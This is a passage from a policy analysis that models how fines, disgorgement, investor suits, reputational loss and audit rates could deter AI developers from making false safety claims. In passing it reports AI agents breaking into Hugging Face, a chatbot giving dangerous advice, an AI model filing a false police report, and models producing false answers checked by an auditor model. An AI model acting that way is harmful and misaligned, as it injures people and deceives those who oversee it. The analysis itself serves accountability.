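| Chance of punishment | Fine needed | Violations needed at $2,500 each |
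|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 80,000 |
| 18.5% (yearly audit) | $1.1 billion | About 430,000 |
| 10% | $2 billion | 800,000 |
| 5% (no audits) | $4 billion | 1.6 million |

A popular chatbot has far more than 1.6 million users, so a $4 billion penalty is possible in theory. But few users open a system card, and the state would need evidence that they saw the claim. A false statement in an advertisement or on the sign-up screen would produce a much higher count of violations than the same statement on page 70 of a technical document. This is reasonable in consumer law, where a lie that reaches more people usually does more damage, but it works poorly for safety claims because the readers who matter most may be a few regulators, insurers and large customers.

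Judges also have discretion over the amount, and under the Unfair Competition Law they are to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. A developer deciding whether to lie can't predict whether it risks $2,500 or $250 million. The larger figure might deter a company that dislikes risk, but one that trusts its lawyers might plan on the smaller. A limit set as a multiple of the gain, as in New York's criminal law, wouldn't depend on the number of readers.

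### Other states, private plaintiffs and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave children instructions for suicide. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports that the complaint opens with a picture of an OpenAI blog post about working with experts to reduce risks to users, followed by the words "Not so".

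A claim to work with experts is about process, but most of Florida's case is about how the chatbot behaves. Florida can test that by using the chatbot and can call injured users as witnesses, while California has to show what happened inside OpenAI's laboratory. A lie about a skipped evaluation is closer to the California case, and is harder to prove than a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children.

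Florida's consumer law also allows higher penalties, up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. At that rate, penalties for 20,000 violations would equal the hypothetical developer's gain. With a yearly audit, penalties for about 108,000 would be needed to deter the lie. Florida's Attorney General also wants to hold Altman himself responsible, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. A personal penalty may concern an executive more than a much larger one that falls on shareholders, unless the company can reimburse him.

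At least seven other states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press, and Myrow reports that 15 have demanded that it preserve its Hugging Face records. One false claim could therefore bring a national developer penalties in many states. This would raise F more than p, because the state cases would probably depend on the same evidence. If the first state can't prove that the evaluation never happened, the others will probably fail too.

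Private groups have also sued. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. These plaintiffs are asking for a court order, and private parties can't collect the $2,500 penalties, so their suits add little to F directly. But they can raise p, because a court can force a defendant to hand over documents that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see.

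Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, sees the same benefit in California's suit. A judge might order better safeguards, and pretrial disclosure might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes that a settlement could end the case before the public learns much.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow warns could take years. The agency can act against deceptive claims anywhere in the country, but it usually can't fine a company for its first one. It first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and the company then risks a fine of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook, for example, agreed to an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC therefore adds almost nothing to F for the invented developer's first lie, though the penalty for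 a second lie after an order could ruin the company.

### Giving up the profit

A court that orders disgorgement takes back the gain on top of the fine. Lying then pays only if (1 − p) × G > p × F, so deterring it requires

p ≥ G / (F + G).

If G is $200 million and the fine is $1 million, p has to be at least 200/201, or 99.5%. If the fine is $600 million, the maximum under a 3% cap on last year's turnover, p has to be at least 25%.

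| Fine | p needed if the developer keeps the gain | p needed with disgorgement |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No p is high enough | 99.5% |
| $10 million | No p is high enough | 95.2% |
| $600 million | 33.3% | 25% |
| $1.8 billion | 11.1% | 10% |

Disgorgement deters as much as an extra $200 million fine would. It adds p × G to the expected penalty, or $37 million with a yearly audit and $10 million without one. It can't deter the lie by itself unless the developer is certain to be caught, just as making shoplifters return what they took wouldn't stop shoplifting. Disgorgement helps most when the fine is already large and p is moderate, as with the $600 million fine.

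Courts have to measure G first. As IBTimes UK explains, OpenAI would give up only profits the court finds it gained through the misconduct. Those profits could be hard to show in the California case. The agents earned nothing by breaking into Hugging Face, so the state may have to argue that cheap, loosely supervised testing let OpenAI develop models faster, and then estimate what the extra speed was worth. The gain is easier to measure for the invented developer, which sold a model for 20 days when it should have been testing it.

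The developer could still dispute how much it had gained. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court limited a similar federal remedy to net profits, after legitimate expenses. A company with a big overall loss might claim that it has no profit to give up, so the court would have to use the marginal profit from the early release. If the court recovered only half the true gain, the developer would keep $100 million. With a $1 million fine, no p would then be high enough to deter the false claim. With a $600 million fine, the p needed would rise from 25% to 28.6%.

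Since 2024, California's attorney general has been able to seek disgorgement of a developer's profit under the Unfair Competition Law without matching that profit to customers' losses. Courts had previously limited the law mostly to restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it. Restitution doesn't work well for a skipped evaluation, because customers may have received a model that worked perfectly.

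Bonta's proposed court orders could also be expensive. An order that kept the hypothetical developer's model off the market would cost the developer $10 million a day, so 20 days would cancel the gain from lying. To deter the lie with a yearly audit, though, the expected suspension would have to last about 108 days. A judge issuing such an order is supposed to prevent further harm rather than punish, and would probably let the developer resume sales once it had finished the evaluation.

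### Liability to investors

Investors can sue over a false safety claim if they paid too much for shares because of it. The main American rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, covers private fundraising as well as the stock market. Investors have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something material, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

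The closest precedent comes from mining. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and told investors that its dams met strict standards. Most of the victims weren't investors, but Vale's shares traded in New York, so the SEC could sue for securities fraud. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in disgorgement and interest. That is more than 50 times SB 53's cap for a violation, but only about a quarter of what the invented developer gains by lying. The SEC also acted only after the dam had collapsed. If a developer skipped an evaluation and no accident followed, the SEC might never notice.

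Vague claims give companies a good defence. Courts generally hold that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on general assurances about integrity or commitment, which lawyers call puffery. Investors in Goldman Sachs sued over statements including its claim to have "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court said in 2021 that the more generic a statement is, the less likely it is to affect the share price. In 2023 an appeal court ruled that the investors couldn't sue as a class.

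OpenAI could make a similar argument about any promise of "robust" monitoring. A promise of constant oversight would be harder to defend this way, since a court can ask whether anyone was watching at a given time. The invented developer has no such defence, because whether a 20-day evaluation took place is a question of fact. The defence therefore protects vague claims about process against investors, much as loose wording protects them under SB 53.

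A stock-market listing strengthens investors' legal claims, which may soon matter for a frontier developer because Anthropic has filed a prospectus. A company that sells shares through a registration statement is liable to buyers for any material falsehood in it, even one the company honestly believed. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they checked carefully, so they have a reason to ask for proof that the evaluation happened. This strict rule covers only what the registration statement contains, so a false sentence in a system card would still fall under Rule 10b-5.

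After the listing, investors can usually sue as a class without proving that each of them read the false claim, because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's regular reports. Short sellers can also raise r, because they now have a reason to look for lies. Dyck and colleagues found low detection rates for corporate fraud even at companies that already had this kind of scrutiny.

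Suppose the invented developer is listed and worth $600 billion, ten times its run rate. Its false claim inflates the share price by 1%, which adds $6 billion to its market value. People who bought at the inflated price and still held their shares when the truth came out own a fifth of the company, so they lost $1.2 billion. If they settle for a tenth of that, the developer pays $120 million. The inputs are all guesses, and the 1% is the weakest. If investors don't care whether the evaluation took place, the claim doesn't raise the price and they have no losses to recover.

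Insurance may cover part of the settlement. The company pays the rest, so the loss falls on its current shareholders, some of whom are suing. The settlement still has some deterrent effect, but $120 million paid by an insurer deters less than the same amount paid in fines.

The table adds up the legal penalties for the invented developer, assuming that either all of them are imposed, with probability p, or none are. The total errs in the enforcers' favor because it includes every penalty, uses the highest amount per reader and ignores insurance.

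| Penalty | Amount if imposed | Expected amount, yearly audit | Expected amount, no audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.05 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, 100,000 readers | $250 million | $46 million | $12.5 million |
| Disgorgement | $200 million | $37 million | $10 million |
| Settlement with investors | $120 million | $22 million | $6 million |
| Total | $571 million | $106 million | $29 million |

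The total is more than 500 times the SB 53 fine, but lying is still profitable. Even if the sanction rate were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the expected penalty with a yearly audit would be only about $169 million.

### Loss of reputation

Customers and investors can leave without waiting for a court judgment. Reputational loss therefore depends only on discovery, and the calculation leaves out s, the chance that discovery leads to a legal penalty. For the hypothetical developer, the chance of discovery is 37% with a yearly audit and 10% without one, in each case twice the chance of a legal penalty.

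In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. They measured how much market value each company lost when the news came out. They subtracted the part that corrected the inflated accounts, then the expected legal penalties, and attributed the rest to reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher financing costs. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 to legal penalties, and $2.71 to lost reputation, over 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined.

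This method calculates the reputational loss by subtracting the other two parts from the total, so any error in those parts changes the result. For instance, if investors also learn that the business is worse than they thought, some of the $2.71 is really a correction. But $2.71 would still exceed $0.36 even if the error were fairly large.

Environmental violations look very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that the share prices of listed companies that broke environmental rules also fell, but by about as much as the legal penalties cost, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation. The usual explanation is that a company loses business when it cheats the people it does business with. Investors who were given false accounts will demand better terms next time, but a paint factory's customers still get good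 paint if it pollutes a distant river.

Volkswagen combined the two kinds of misconduct, since it deceived its customers about pollution that mostly harmed other people. It lost about €25 billion in market value in the two trading days after the EPA's notice, and fines, repairs and settlements eventually cost it more than €30 billion. In 2016, the year after the scandal, it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. The case looks more like the environmental pattern, though it is only one company and its investors could only guess at the final cost.

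A false claim about catastrophic risk probably also harms people other than the developer's customers. If the hypothetical developer skips a test for help with biological weapons, the likely victims are strangers, and its customers still get a model that writes good code, 20 days early. Those customers have little reason to punish the developer, and even less if nothing went wrong.

One reason to expect something closer to the fraud pattern is that business customers rely on many other claims they can't check, such as whether a developer keeps their data private or trains on it. A company caught inventing an evaluation may have lied about those too. I expect a bank or a hospital to worry about this more than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, so the reputational penalty should be larger for developers that sell mainly to businesses.

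OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the matter. The Straits Times reported that the company's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, when it disclosed the attack. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November. Customers may have lost trust, but OpenAI was also holding back models while rivals released theirs.

Whether the hypothetical developer lies depends on which of the two patterns its reputational losses follow. If its claim inflated its value by $6 billion and the fraud ratio applied, it would lose about $16 billion in reputation if caught. With a 37% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $6 billion, 30 times what it gains by lying. Under the environmental pattern, the reputational loss is close to zero, and the developer faces only the $106 million in legal penalties, which is less than the gain.

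A loss far smaller than the full fraud ratio implies would close that gap. With a yearly audit, the developer would be deterred if discovery cost it another $255 million in profit, or 0.04% of its value. It would lose that much if one customer the size of Anthropic's five largest left for just under three months, assuming half of what the customer pays is profit. Without audits, the developer would have to lose $1.7 billion in profit, or the same customer for about a year and a half.

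However, if the developer settles early, admits nothing and keeps the evidence sealed, customers may never learn that the evaluation was missing and so may not react. A prosecutor who accepts such a deal in return for a larger fine could easily weaken deterrence. With a yearly audit, publicity that costs the developer $255 million when the false claim is discovered deters as much as an extra $510 million in fines, because the fine also depends on the prosecutor winning in court.

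## Setting the audit rate

Audits cost money, and few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, so a regulator has to choose which claims to check and how often. Economists have modeled the choice of claims as a problem of costly state verification, in which one party knows a fact and reports it, and the other can check the report only at a cost. They have used inspection games to study whether the regulator will carry out the audits it announces.

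### Costly state verification

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) modelled a contract between an investor and a firm. Only the firm sees how much its project earned, and checking costs money. Before the project starts, the two sides agree on how much the firm will pay and which reported earnings will be checked.

If nobody checks the firm's reported profit, the contract has to set the same payment whatever the firm earned, because the firm would otherwise report whichever profit carried the lowest payment. The firm will submit to a check only if the payment plus the cost of the check is less than that fixed sum. Under Townsend's conditions, the best contract is an ordinary loan. A firm that does well pays a fixed amount, and a firm that does badly defaults and has its books checked.

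Suppose the firm owes $100 million. If it pays in full, the investor doesn't need to know whether it earned $110 million or $300 million. If it says it earned only $60 million and hands that over, the investor has a reason to check, since a firm that had earned more might say the same thing.

The investor may not need to check every default, though. In a simpler case, suppose the project can earn only $60 million or $150 million. A firm that earned $150 million keeps $50 million if it pays its debt. If it claims to have earned $60 million, it keeps $90 million when nobody checks and nothing when somebody does, assuming the investor can seize everything. With a 45% chance of a check, lying leaves the firm with $49.5 million on average, slightly less than it keeps by being honest. The investor can therefore leave more than half of all defaults unchecked. Townsend proved with a two-outcome example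 that random checks can work better than checking every default, and acknowledged that this was a major criticism of his main scheme. He also noted that if the punishment for lying had no limit, the chance of a check could be close to zero, much as in Becker's argument for high fines.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) models a tax collector who doesn't know how rich each taxpayer is and can never take more than the taxpayer has, which limits the punishment. In the most efficient schemes, the collector audits low reports most often, because a taxpayer who wants to pay less will report less. The collector never audits the highest report, and has no reason to audit any report that nobody would want to fake. In an example with three levels of wealth, the collector raises the most money, after audit costs, by auditing 60% of the lowest reports, 20% of the middle ones and none of the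 highest.

Border and Sobel also found that an honest taxpayer should get money back after an audit, or at least never pay more. The refund encourages honesty because a taxpayer caught lying can't collect it. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the analysis to taxpayers who dislike risk, and again found that a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose audits show they told the truth.

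### Which claims to audit

A safety regulator should suspect favourable reports, just as a tax collector should suspect low reported incomes. The hypothetical developer gains $200 million by falsely claiming to have run its 20-day evaluation. It gains nothing by falsely claiming to have skipped the evaluation, so auditing that admission wouldn't deter any lies. Partial admissions need some checking, since a developer that ran no evaluation might claim to have stopped after 10 days.

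To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that only audits expose lies (r = 0) and that every exposed lie leads to a fine (s = 1). The punishment probability is then a × d, and the lowest audit rate that makes the lie unprofitable is

a = G / (d × F).

The table uses a fine of $600 million, which is 3% of the invented developer's turnover last year, and a catch rate of 0.5.

| What the developer says | Gain if it ran nothing | Audit rate needed |
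|---|---|---|
| "We ran the evaluation for 20 days" | $200 million | 67% |
| "We ran it for 10 days" | $100 million | 33% |
| "We didn't run it" | None | 0% |

Matching the audit rate to the gain from a false claim saves a lot of money. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims in a year, of which 10 would each earn it $200 million if false and 90 would each earn it $2 million. The regulator has to audit 67% of the valuable claims but only 0.67% of the others, or about seven claims in all. Auditing 67% of all claims would take 67 audits and, at $5 million each, cost about $300 million more a year.

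Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive a similar rule for auditing people who apply for loans or welfare benefits. The audit rate for each kind of report rises with what a liar would gain from making it and falls as the penalty rises. They assume that a person who does equally well by lying and by telling the truth will do whatever is worse for the regulator. Under that cautious assumption, a rate of exactly two thirds would not deter lying, so the regulator should set the rate a little higher.

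The formula also shows that the regulator needs more auditors when the maximum fine is lower. With a fine of $1.8 billion, it needs to audit only 22% of the claims about 20-day evaluations. With a fine of $400 million it has to audit all of them, and with a smaller fine even auditing every claim wouldn't deter the lie.

Refunds could help where the law caps fines too low. If developers received $50 million after a clean audit, one that lied and failed the audit would miss out on that money and also pay the fine. But few legislators would vote to pay companies $50 million for making true claims, and a developer that lied and fooled the auditor would also collect the money. A deposit that the developer forfeits if an auditor proves its claim false would deter lying just as well and cost the public nothing, although a court might treat the deposit as a fine and apply the cap to it.

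### When an audit doesn't reveal the truth

Townsend assumed that a check reveals the firm's profit "without error", and Border and Sobel assumed the same about wealth. This assumption fits AI developers worst. With a perfect auditor and a $600 million fine, the regulator could deter the hypothetical developer by auditing a third of its claims. If auditors catch only half of the false claims they examine, the regulator has to audit two thirds. If they catch less than a third, the developer would still expect to profit from false claims even if every claim were audited. The Arthur Andersen evidence suggests that financial auditors catch only about a quarter of frauds.

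Mistaken fines raise the necessary audit rate too. If 5% of audits of true claims lead to a fine, the rate rises from 67% to 74%. Mistaken fines are also a reason not to combine enormous fines with very rare audits, since an honest developer would then face a small chance of ruin.

The regulator also needs to know how much the developer gains from lying. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies audits of agents whose preferences the auditor doesn't know, and concludes that an effective scheme usually needs either extensive knowledge of the agents or a substantial punishment. A regulator of AI developers may have neither. If it sets a 70% audit rate because it thinks the gain is $200 million, but the gain is really $400 million, the developer will lie every time.

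*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can only test a company's model from the outside. Each company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, whose value depends on the test results. The regulator wants to design the licences so that only companies that meet its standard expect to earn back the fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the set of failing results is closed and convex, which means roughly that any random mixture of failing models must also fail. Otherwise, a company could switch at random between two bad models and pass. A long checklist often violates this condition, even if each item could be enforced alone.

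Singh and colleagues treat rules about a model's unobservable internals as unenforceable for such a regulator. The same reasoning applies to a developer's claim that it ran an evaluation, because identical models give the same test results whether or not the evaluation took place. If two companies have identical models and only one is lying, no licence can exclude that company and still admit the other. The regulator therefore still needs inside audits, and has to set audit rates and fines based on how often those audits catch false claims.

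### The inspection game

All these audit rates assume that the regulator audits as often as it announced. In an inspection game, the inspector instead decides each time whether an audit is worth the effort, and the developer decides whether to lie, without either knowing the other's choice.

G stays at $200 million, F at $600 million and d at 0.5, with r = 0 and s = 1. An audit costs the inspector $5 million, and catching a lie is worth $100 million to it. The $100 million covers whatever motivates the inspector, such as preventing harm or getting public credit. The table gives average results in millions of dollars.

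| Choices | Developer's result | Inspector's result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies, inspector audits | 200 − 0.5 × 600 = −100 | 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 |
| Developer lies, no audit | 200 | 0 |
| Developer is honest, inspector audits | 0 | −5 |
| Developer is honest, no audit | 0 | 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the inspector and the developer is stable. If the inspector never audits, the developer lies, so the inspector starts auditing everything. The developer then becomes honest, and the inspector stops auditing to save the $5 million each audit costs, which makes lying profitable again. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to randomize, with probabilities set so that the other can't do better by changing its own.

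The developer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when its gain from lying equals the expected fine. If a is the audit rate, then 200 = a × 0.5 × 600, so a is 67%. The inspector is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected value of catching false claims equals the cost of an audit. If q is the share of claims that are false, then q × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so q is 10%.

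The fine doesn't appear in the equation for q. Doubling it to $1.2 billion halves the audit rate to 33% and leaves the lying rate at 10%. Researchers call this the paradox of penalties. A heavier fine makes the developer more cautious, which makes audits less rewarding. The inspector then audits less often, until lying is as attractive as before.

| Change to the example | Audit rate | Lying rate |
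|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to $1.2 billion | 33% | 10% |
| Cost of an audit halved to $2.5 million | 67% | 5% |
| Value of catching a lie doubled to $200 million | 67% | 5% |
| Catch rate raised to 0.8 | 42% | 6% |
| Fine cut to $1 million | 100% | 100% |

The last row uses California's cap on fines. The audit rate would have to be 40,000% to make the developer indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so it always lies. The inspector audits every claim, catches half the lies and collects the fines, but deters no one. Raising the fine doesn't reduce lying until it passes $400 million, where the expected fine exceeds the gain from lying if every claim is audited. Lying then falls from 100% to 10%, and raising the fine further doesn't reduce it. The paradox applies only above $400 million, and the caps in American state laws on frontier AI are far below that.

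### Is the paradox real?

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the paradox famous in 1989. He accused other scholars of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of assuming that the police have a fixed chance of turning up whatever criminals do. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook replied in 1990 that a game between two players who meet once is too simple to support conclusions about real enforcement.

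Tsebelis's algebra is correct for his game, so the dispute is over how well the game describes a regulator. The game requires the inspector to notice when lying falls and then audit less. A real agency would probably take years to do this, because it rarely learns how many lies it missed. If the fine doubled while the audit rate stayed at 67%, the hypothetical developer would face an expected fine of $400 million and would stop lying until the inspector lowered the audit rate.

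The game also assumes that the inspector doesn't benefit from a larger fine. If catching a lie were worth the full $600 million fine to the inspector instead of $100 million, the lying rate would be 1.7%, and doubling the fine would halve that rate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that does benefit from fines. The auditor checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model, and its payoff includes the expected revenue from fines, minus the cost of auditing. The paper also lets the chance of detection vary in a more realistic, nonlinear way, but as a result no simple formula describes the equilibrium.

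Laboratory tests support part of the theory. In 2009, Heiko Rauhut reported an experiment in which some participants could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. When punishments were more severe, the inspectors checked less, as Tsebelis would predict. But the potential thieves also stole less, which shouldn't happen in equilibrium.

People respond to their own rewards more than they would in equilibrium. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt showed this in 2001 with a game in which, at equilibrium, a player chooses each of two options half the time, even if one of that player's payoffs changes. When they raised that payoff from 80 cents to $3.20, 96% of players chose the option that offered it. If developers behave similarly, heavier fines will reduce lying even when the inspector is free to cut back. But a company with lawyers and a lot at stake may calculate more carefully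 than a student playing for a few dollars, so heavier fines could reduce lying less among developers than the laboratory results suggest.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an inspection game to AI models instead of AI developers. One model solves a problem, and another decides whether to check the answer. With the figures from the invented example, the paper's formula gives the same 67% audit rate and 10% lying rate. The paper also includes a loss to the auditor when it checks a good answer and raises a false alarm. If the safety inspector lost another $10 million in complaints and political trouble each time it audited an honest developer, the lying rate would rise from 10% to 25%, because the inspector would have to expect more lies before risking an audit. A developer that complains loudly about every audit may therefore make lying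 easier for all developers.

The two models don't reliably settle into this game's equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards while the models learn. In programming tests with a small model, this cut false answers by up to 52%. A regulator can't adjust a statute that often, so periods of heavy auditing after scandals may alternate with years of neglect.

### Committing to an audit rate

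A legislature can avoid the paradox by fixing the audit rate in advance. Suppose a statute requires the inspector to audit 70% of claims like the invented developer's. The expected fine is 0.7 × 0.5 × $600 million, or $210 million, so the lying rate falls from 10% to zero. Audits cost an average of $3.5 million per claim, less than $200,000 more than the $3.3 million they cost when the inspector decides for itself.

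A heavier fine is useful again under such a statute. If the fine doubles to $1.2 billion, the law can require audits of 35% of claims and the developer still faces an expected fine of $210 million for lying. The lying rate stays at zero and the cost of auditing halves. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, a regulator that commits to its audit rates first is never worse off with a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit.

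The promise is hard to keep because, once it deters false claims, the inspector knows that each audit will cost $5 million and find nothing. A scheme with refunds is even harder to keep going, since the inspector also has to pay the honest developers it audits. Border and Sobel describe the same problem for their brigands, who have promised to leave an honest village alone after searching it but would gain more by taking everything. They suggest that the brigands might set up a bureaucracy whose officials have reasons to keep the promise.

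A statute serves the same purpose if it requires audits instead of allowing them, as the Illinois law will from 2028. The legislature also has to protect the funding for audits, because a regulator with a legal duty to audit 70% of claims and a budget for 20% will audit 20%. In one kind of contract surveyed in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), the employer either inspects the worker or pays the worker what the inspection would have cost, so it saves nothing by skipping the inspection. A legislature could get a similar effect by putting $5 million per required audit into a fund that the regulator can spend only on audits.

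Delegation is another option. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that can't bind itself to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. It does worse if it keeps control and commits itself directly to the same totals. For audits of AI developers, the difficulty would be finding a suitable total to reward. A manager paid by the number of lies caught would audit the claims most likely to be false and neglect those that are true only because developers expect an audit.

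Reputation may also help. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which users can base their trust in AI systems on the regulator's public reputation, and governments reward regulators that catch developers breaking the rules. Such a regulator has a reason to keep auditing after developers have become honest. However, the players were language models, so their behavior is weak evidence about real agencies.

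Commitment also prevents the auditor from using what it learns. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares setting the level of verification in advance with leaving it to professional judgment. Depending on the conditions, either can lead to lower audit risk, the chance that something is wrong and neither the auditor's work nor the verification reveals it. For process claims, a sensible compromise would be for the law to fix the number of audits and guarantee the auditor's right to see raw records, but let the auditor decide which records to pull.

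### Random, yearly and triggered audits

Random audits suit a regulator that has more claims than it can check. The regulator should randomly select the claims to audit after developers have made them, so that developers can't lie only in the claims they know won't be audited. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) is about a fund-holder that can audit only some of the people asking for money. The fund-holder audits at random among those who ask for more than a certain amount. A regulator could do the same among developers that claim to have completed their most expensive tests.

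The pool of claims would be very small for frontier AI, so one extra audit team can determine whether a developer gains from lying. If five developers make such a claim and the regulator has three teams that can each audit one, each claim has a 60% chance of an audit. That is below the 67% needed to deter the hypothetical developer. A fourth team raises the chance to 80%, which is enough.

A yearly audit of every developer is easier to write into law and to verify. The developer knows that the auditor is coming, but this matters less than it did for Volkswagen, whose cars could lower their emissions during the test and raise them afterwards. The audit checks a past event, so a developer that falsely claimed to have run an evaluation in March can't make the claim true by running it in December. It could still alter its records before the audit, so the auditor should receive a copy of the logs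 when the developer makes the claim.

Yearly audits still have to be good. Return to the more realistic assumptions that other routes expose 10% of lies (r = 0.1) and that half of exposed lies lead to a fine (s = 0.5). To deter the invented developer with a $600 million fine, p has to be one third. If the auditor examines the claim every year,

0.5 × [1 − (1 − d) × 0.9] = 1/3,

which gives d = 63%. That is more than twice the 0.3 assumed earlier for a yearly audit. The table shows how the necessary catch rate changes with the penalty.

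| Penalty for a proven lie | Catch rate a yearly audit needs |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 100% |
| $600 million | 63% |
| $600 million plus disgorgement of the $200 million gain | 44% |
| $1.2 billion | 26% |
| $1.8 billion | 14% |

If auditors examine only some of the claims, a × d must reach the figure in the table. With a $600 million fine, even an auditor who caught 70% of the lies among the claims examined would have to examine 90% of all claims.

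Later audits may catch some lies that earlier ones missed, but they will tend to miss the same lies if they rely on the same records. The developer will probably have replaced the model within two or three years anyway.

Triggered audits follow a warning sign, such as a tip from an employee or an evaluation that finished suspiciously fast. They make good use of an auditor's time. Suppose one lie in five leaves such a sign, and auditors who follow up catch 60% of those lies. Triggered audits then expose 12% of all lies, while randomly auditing one claim in five with a 30% catch rate exposes only 6%. But they won't deter a developer that is confident its lie will leave no sign, and a skipped evaluation may well leave none. Triggered audits therefore work best as an addition to random or yearly audits.

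A long run of favorable reports can also be a reason to audit. *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2011) models people who start with low incomes and at some point move permanently to high ones, which they may hide. The best policy does not audit a person who reports a low income at first, but starts auditing with some probability once the low reports have gone on long enough. A developer that reports after every release that its model is still below a dangerous capability threshold is in a similar position. Models keep improving, so each such report is a little less likely to be true than the one before, and the regulator should become more likely to audit as the reports accumulate.

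Das and colleagues find that a regulator does no better by adjusting its audit rates to the overall pattern of reports than by fixing them in advance. But they assume a population so large that no individual affects the pattern, and in an industry with five or six leading companies, each company affects it.

### Auditing past violators more often

In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed a different way to use scarce inspectors. He wanted to explain why most American companies seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator seldom inspects one group of companies, the lenient group, and often inspects another, the strict group. A company caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and can return after an inspection finds it complying.

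A company in the strict group wants both to avoid the fine and to return to the lenient group, so the regulator can get some compliance with a fine too small to deter anyone by itself. But the lenient group is attractive partly because companies can get away with violations there. That may be tolerable for minor pollution, where the regulator cares about total pollution. It is much harder to accept for tests of catastrophic risk, where one skipped evaluation could matter more than all the others.

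A version for AI developers could make being in the strict group a penalty in itself. Suppose a developer caught lying must wait 10 days for an auditor's approval before each of its next three releases. At $10 million a day, the waits cost the hypothetical developer $300 million, raising its total penalty from $600 million to $900 million. With a catch rate of 0.5 and the simpler assumptions of the inspection game, the necessary audit rate falls from 67% to 44%. This works even where the statute caps fines, as long as the regulator has the legal power to delay releases.

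The regulator shouldn't reduce a developer's audit rate much just because its record is clean. If each audit independently has a 30% chance of catching a lie, a developer that lied before three releases and was audited each time would still have a 34% chance of a clean record.

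## What field experiments show about audits and fines

Every calculation so far assumes that organizations break fewer rules when the expected penalty rises. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but economists have persuaded several governments to audit or inspect people at random, which lets researchers attribute later differences in conduct to the audits. Unlike the laboratory games, these experiments involved officials and companies with a lot to lose. Some found large effects, and one found almost none.

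### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. A year later it sent letters to random members of both groups, warning some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that the chance was 50%.

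People declared more income the year after an audit, and so did people who received a letter. The increase came from income that only the taxpayer reports, such as self-employment earnings. Neither the audits nor the letters had a detectable effect on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports to the tax authority.

There was little evasion to stop on income that third parties report. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), which summarizes an earlier draft, puts evasion at 0.2% to 0.9% for that income and roughly 37% for self-reported income. Self-reported income was only about 5% of all income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

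Hiding either kind of income is tax evasion, so the gap suggests that the chance of discovery strongly affects whether people evade. But the experiment randomized the audits, not the kind of income people earned, and the self-employed may differ from employees in other ways. The 37% figure is probably too low, because auditors miss some cash income, much as they miss most corporate fraud.

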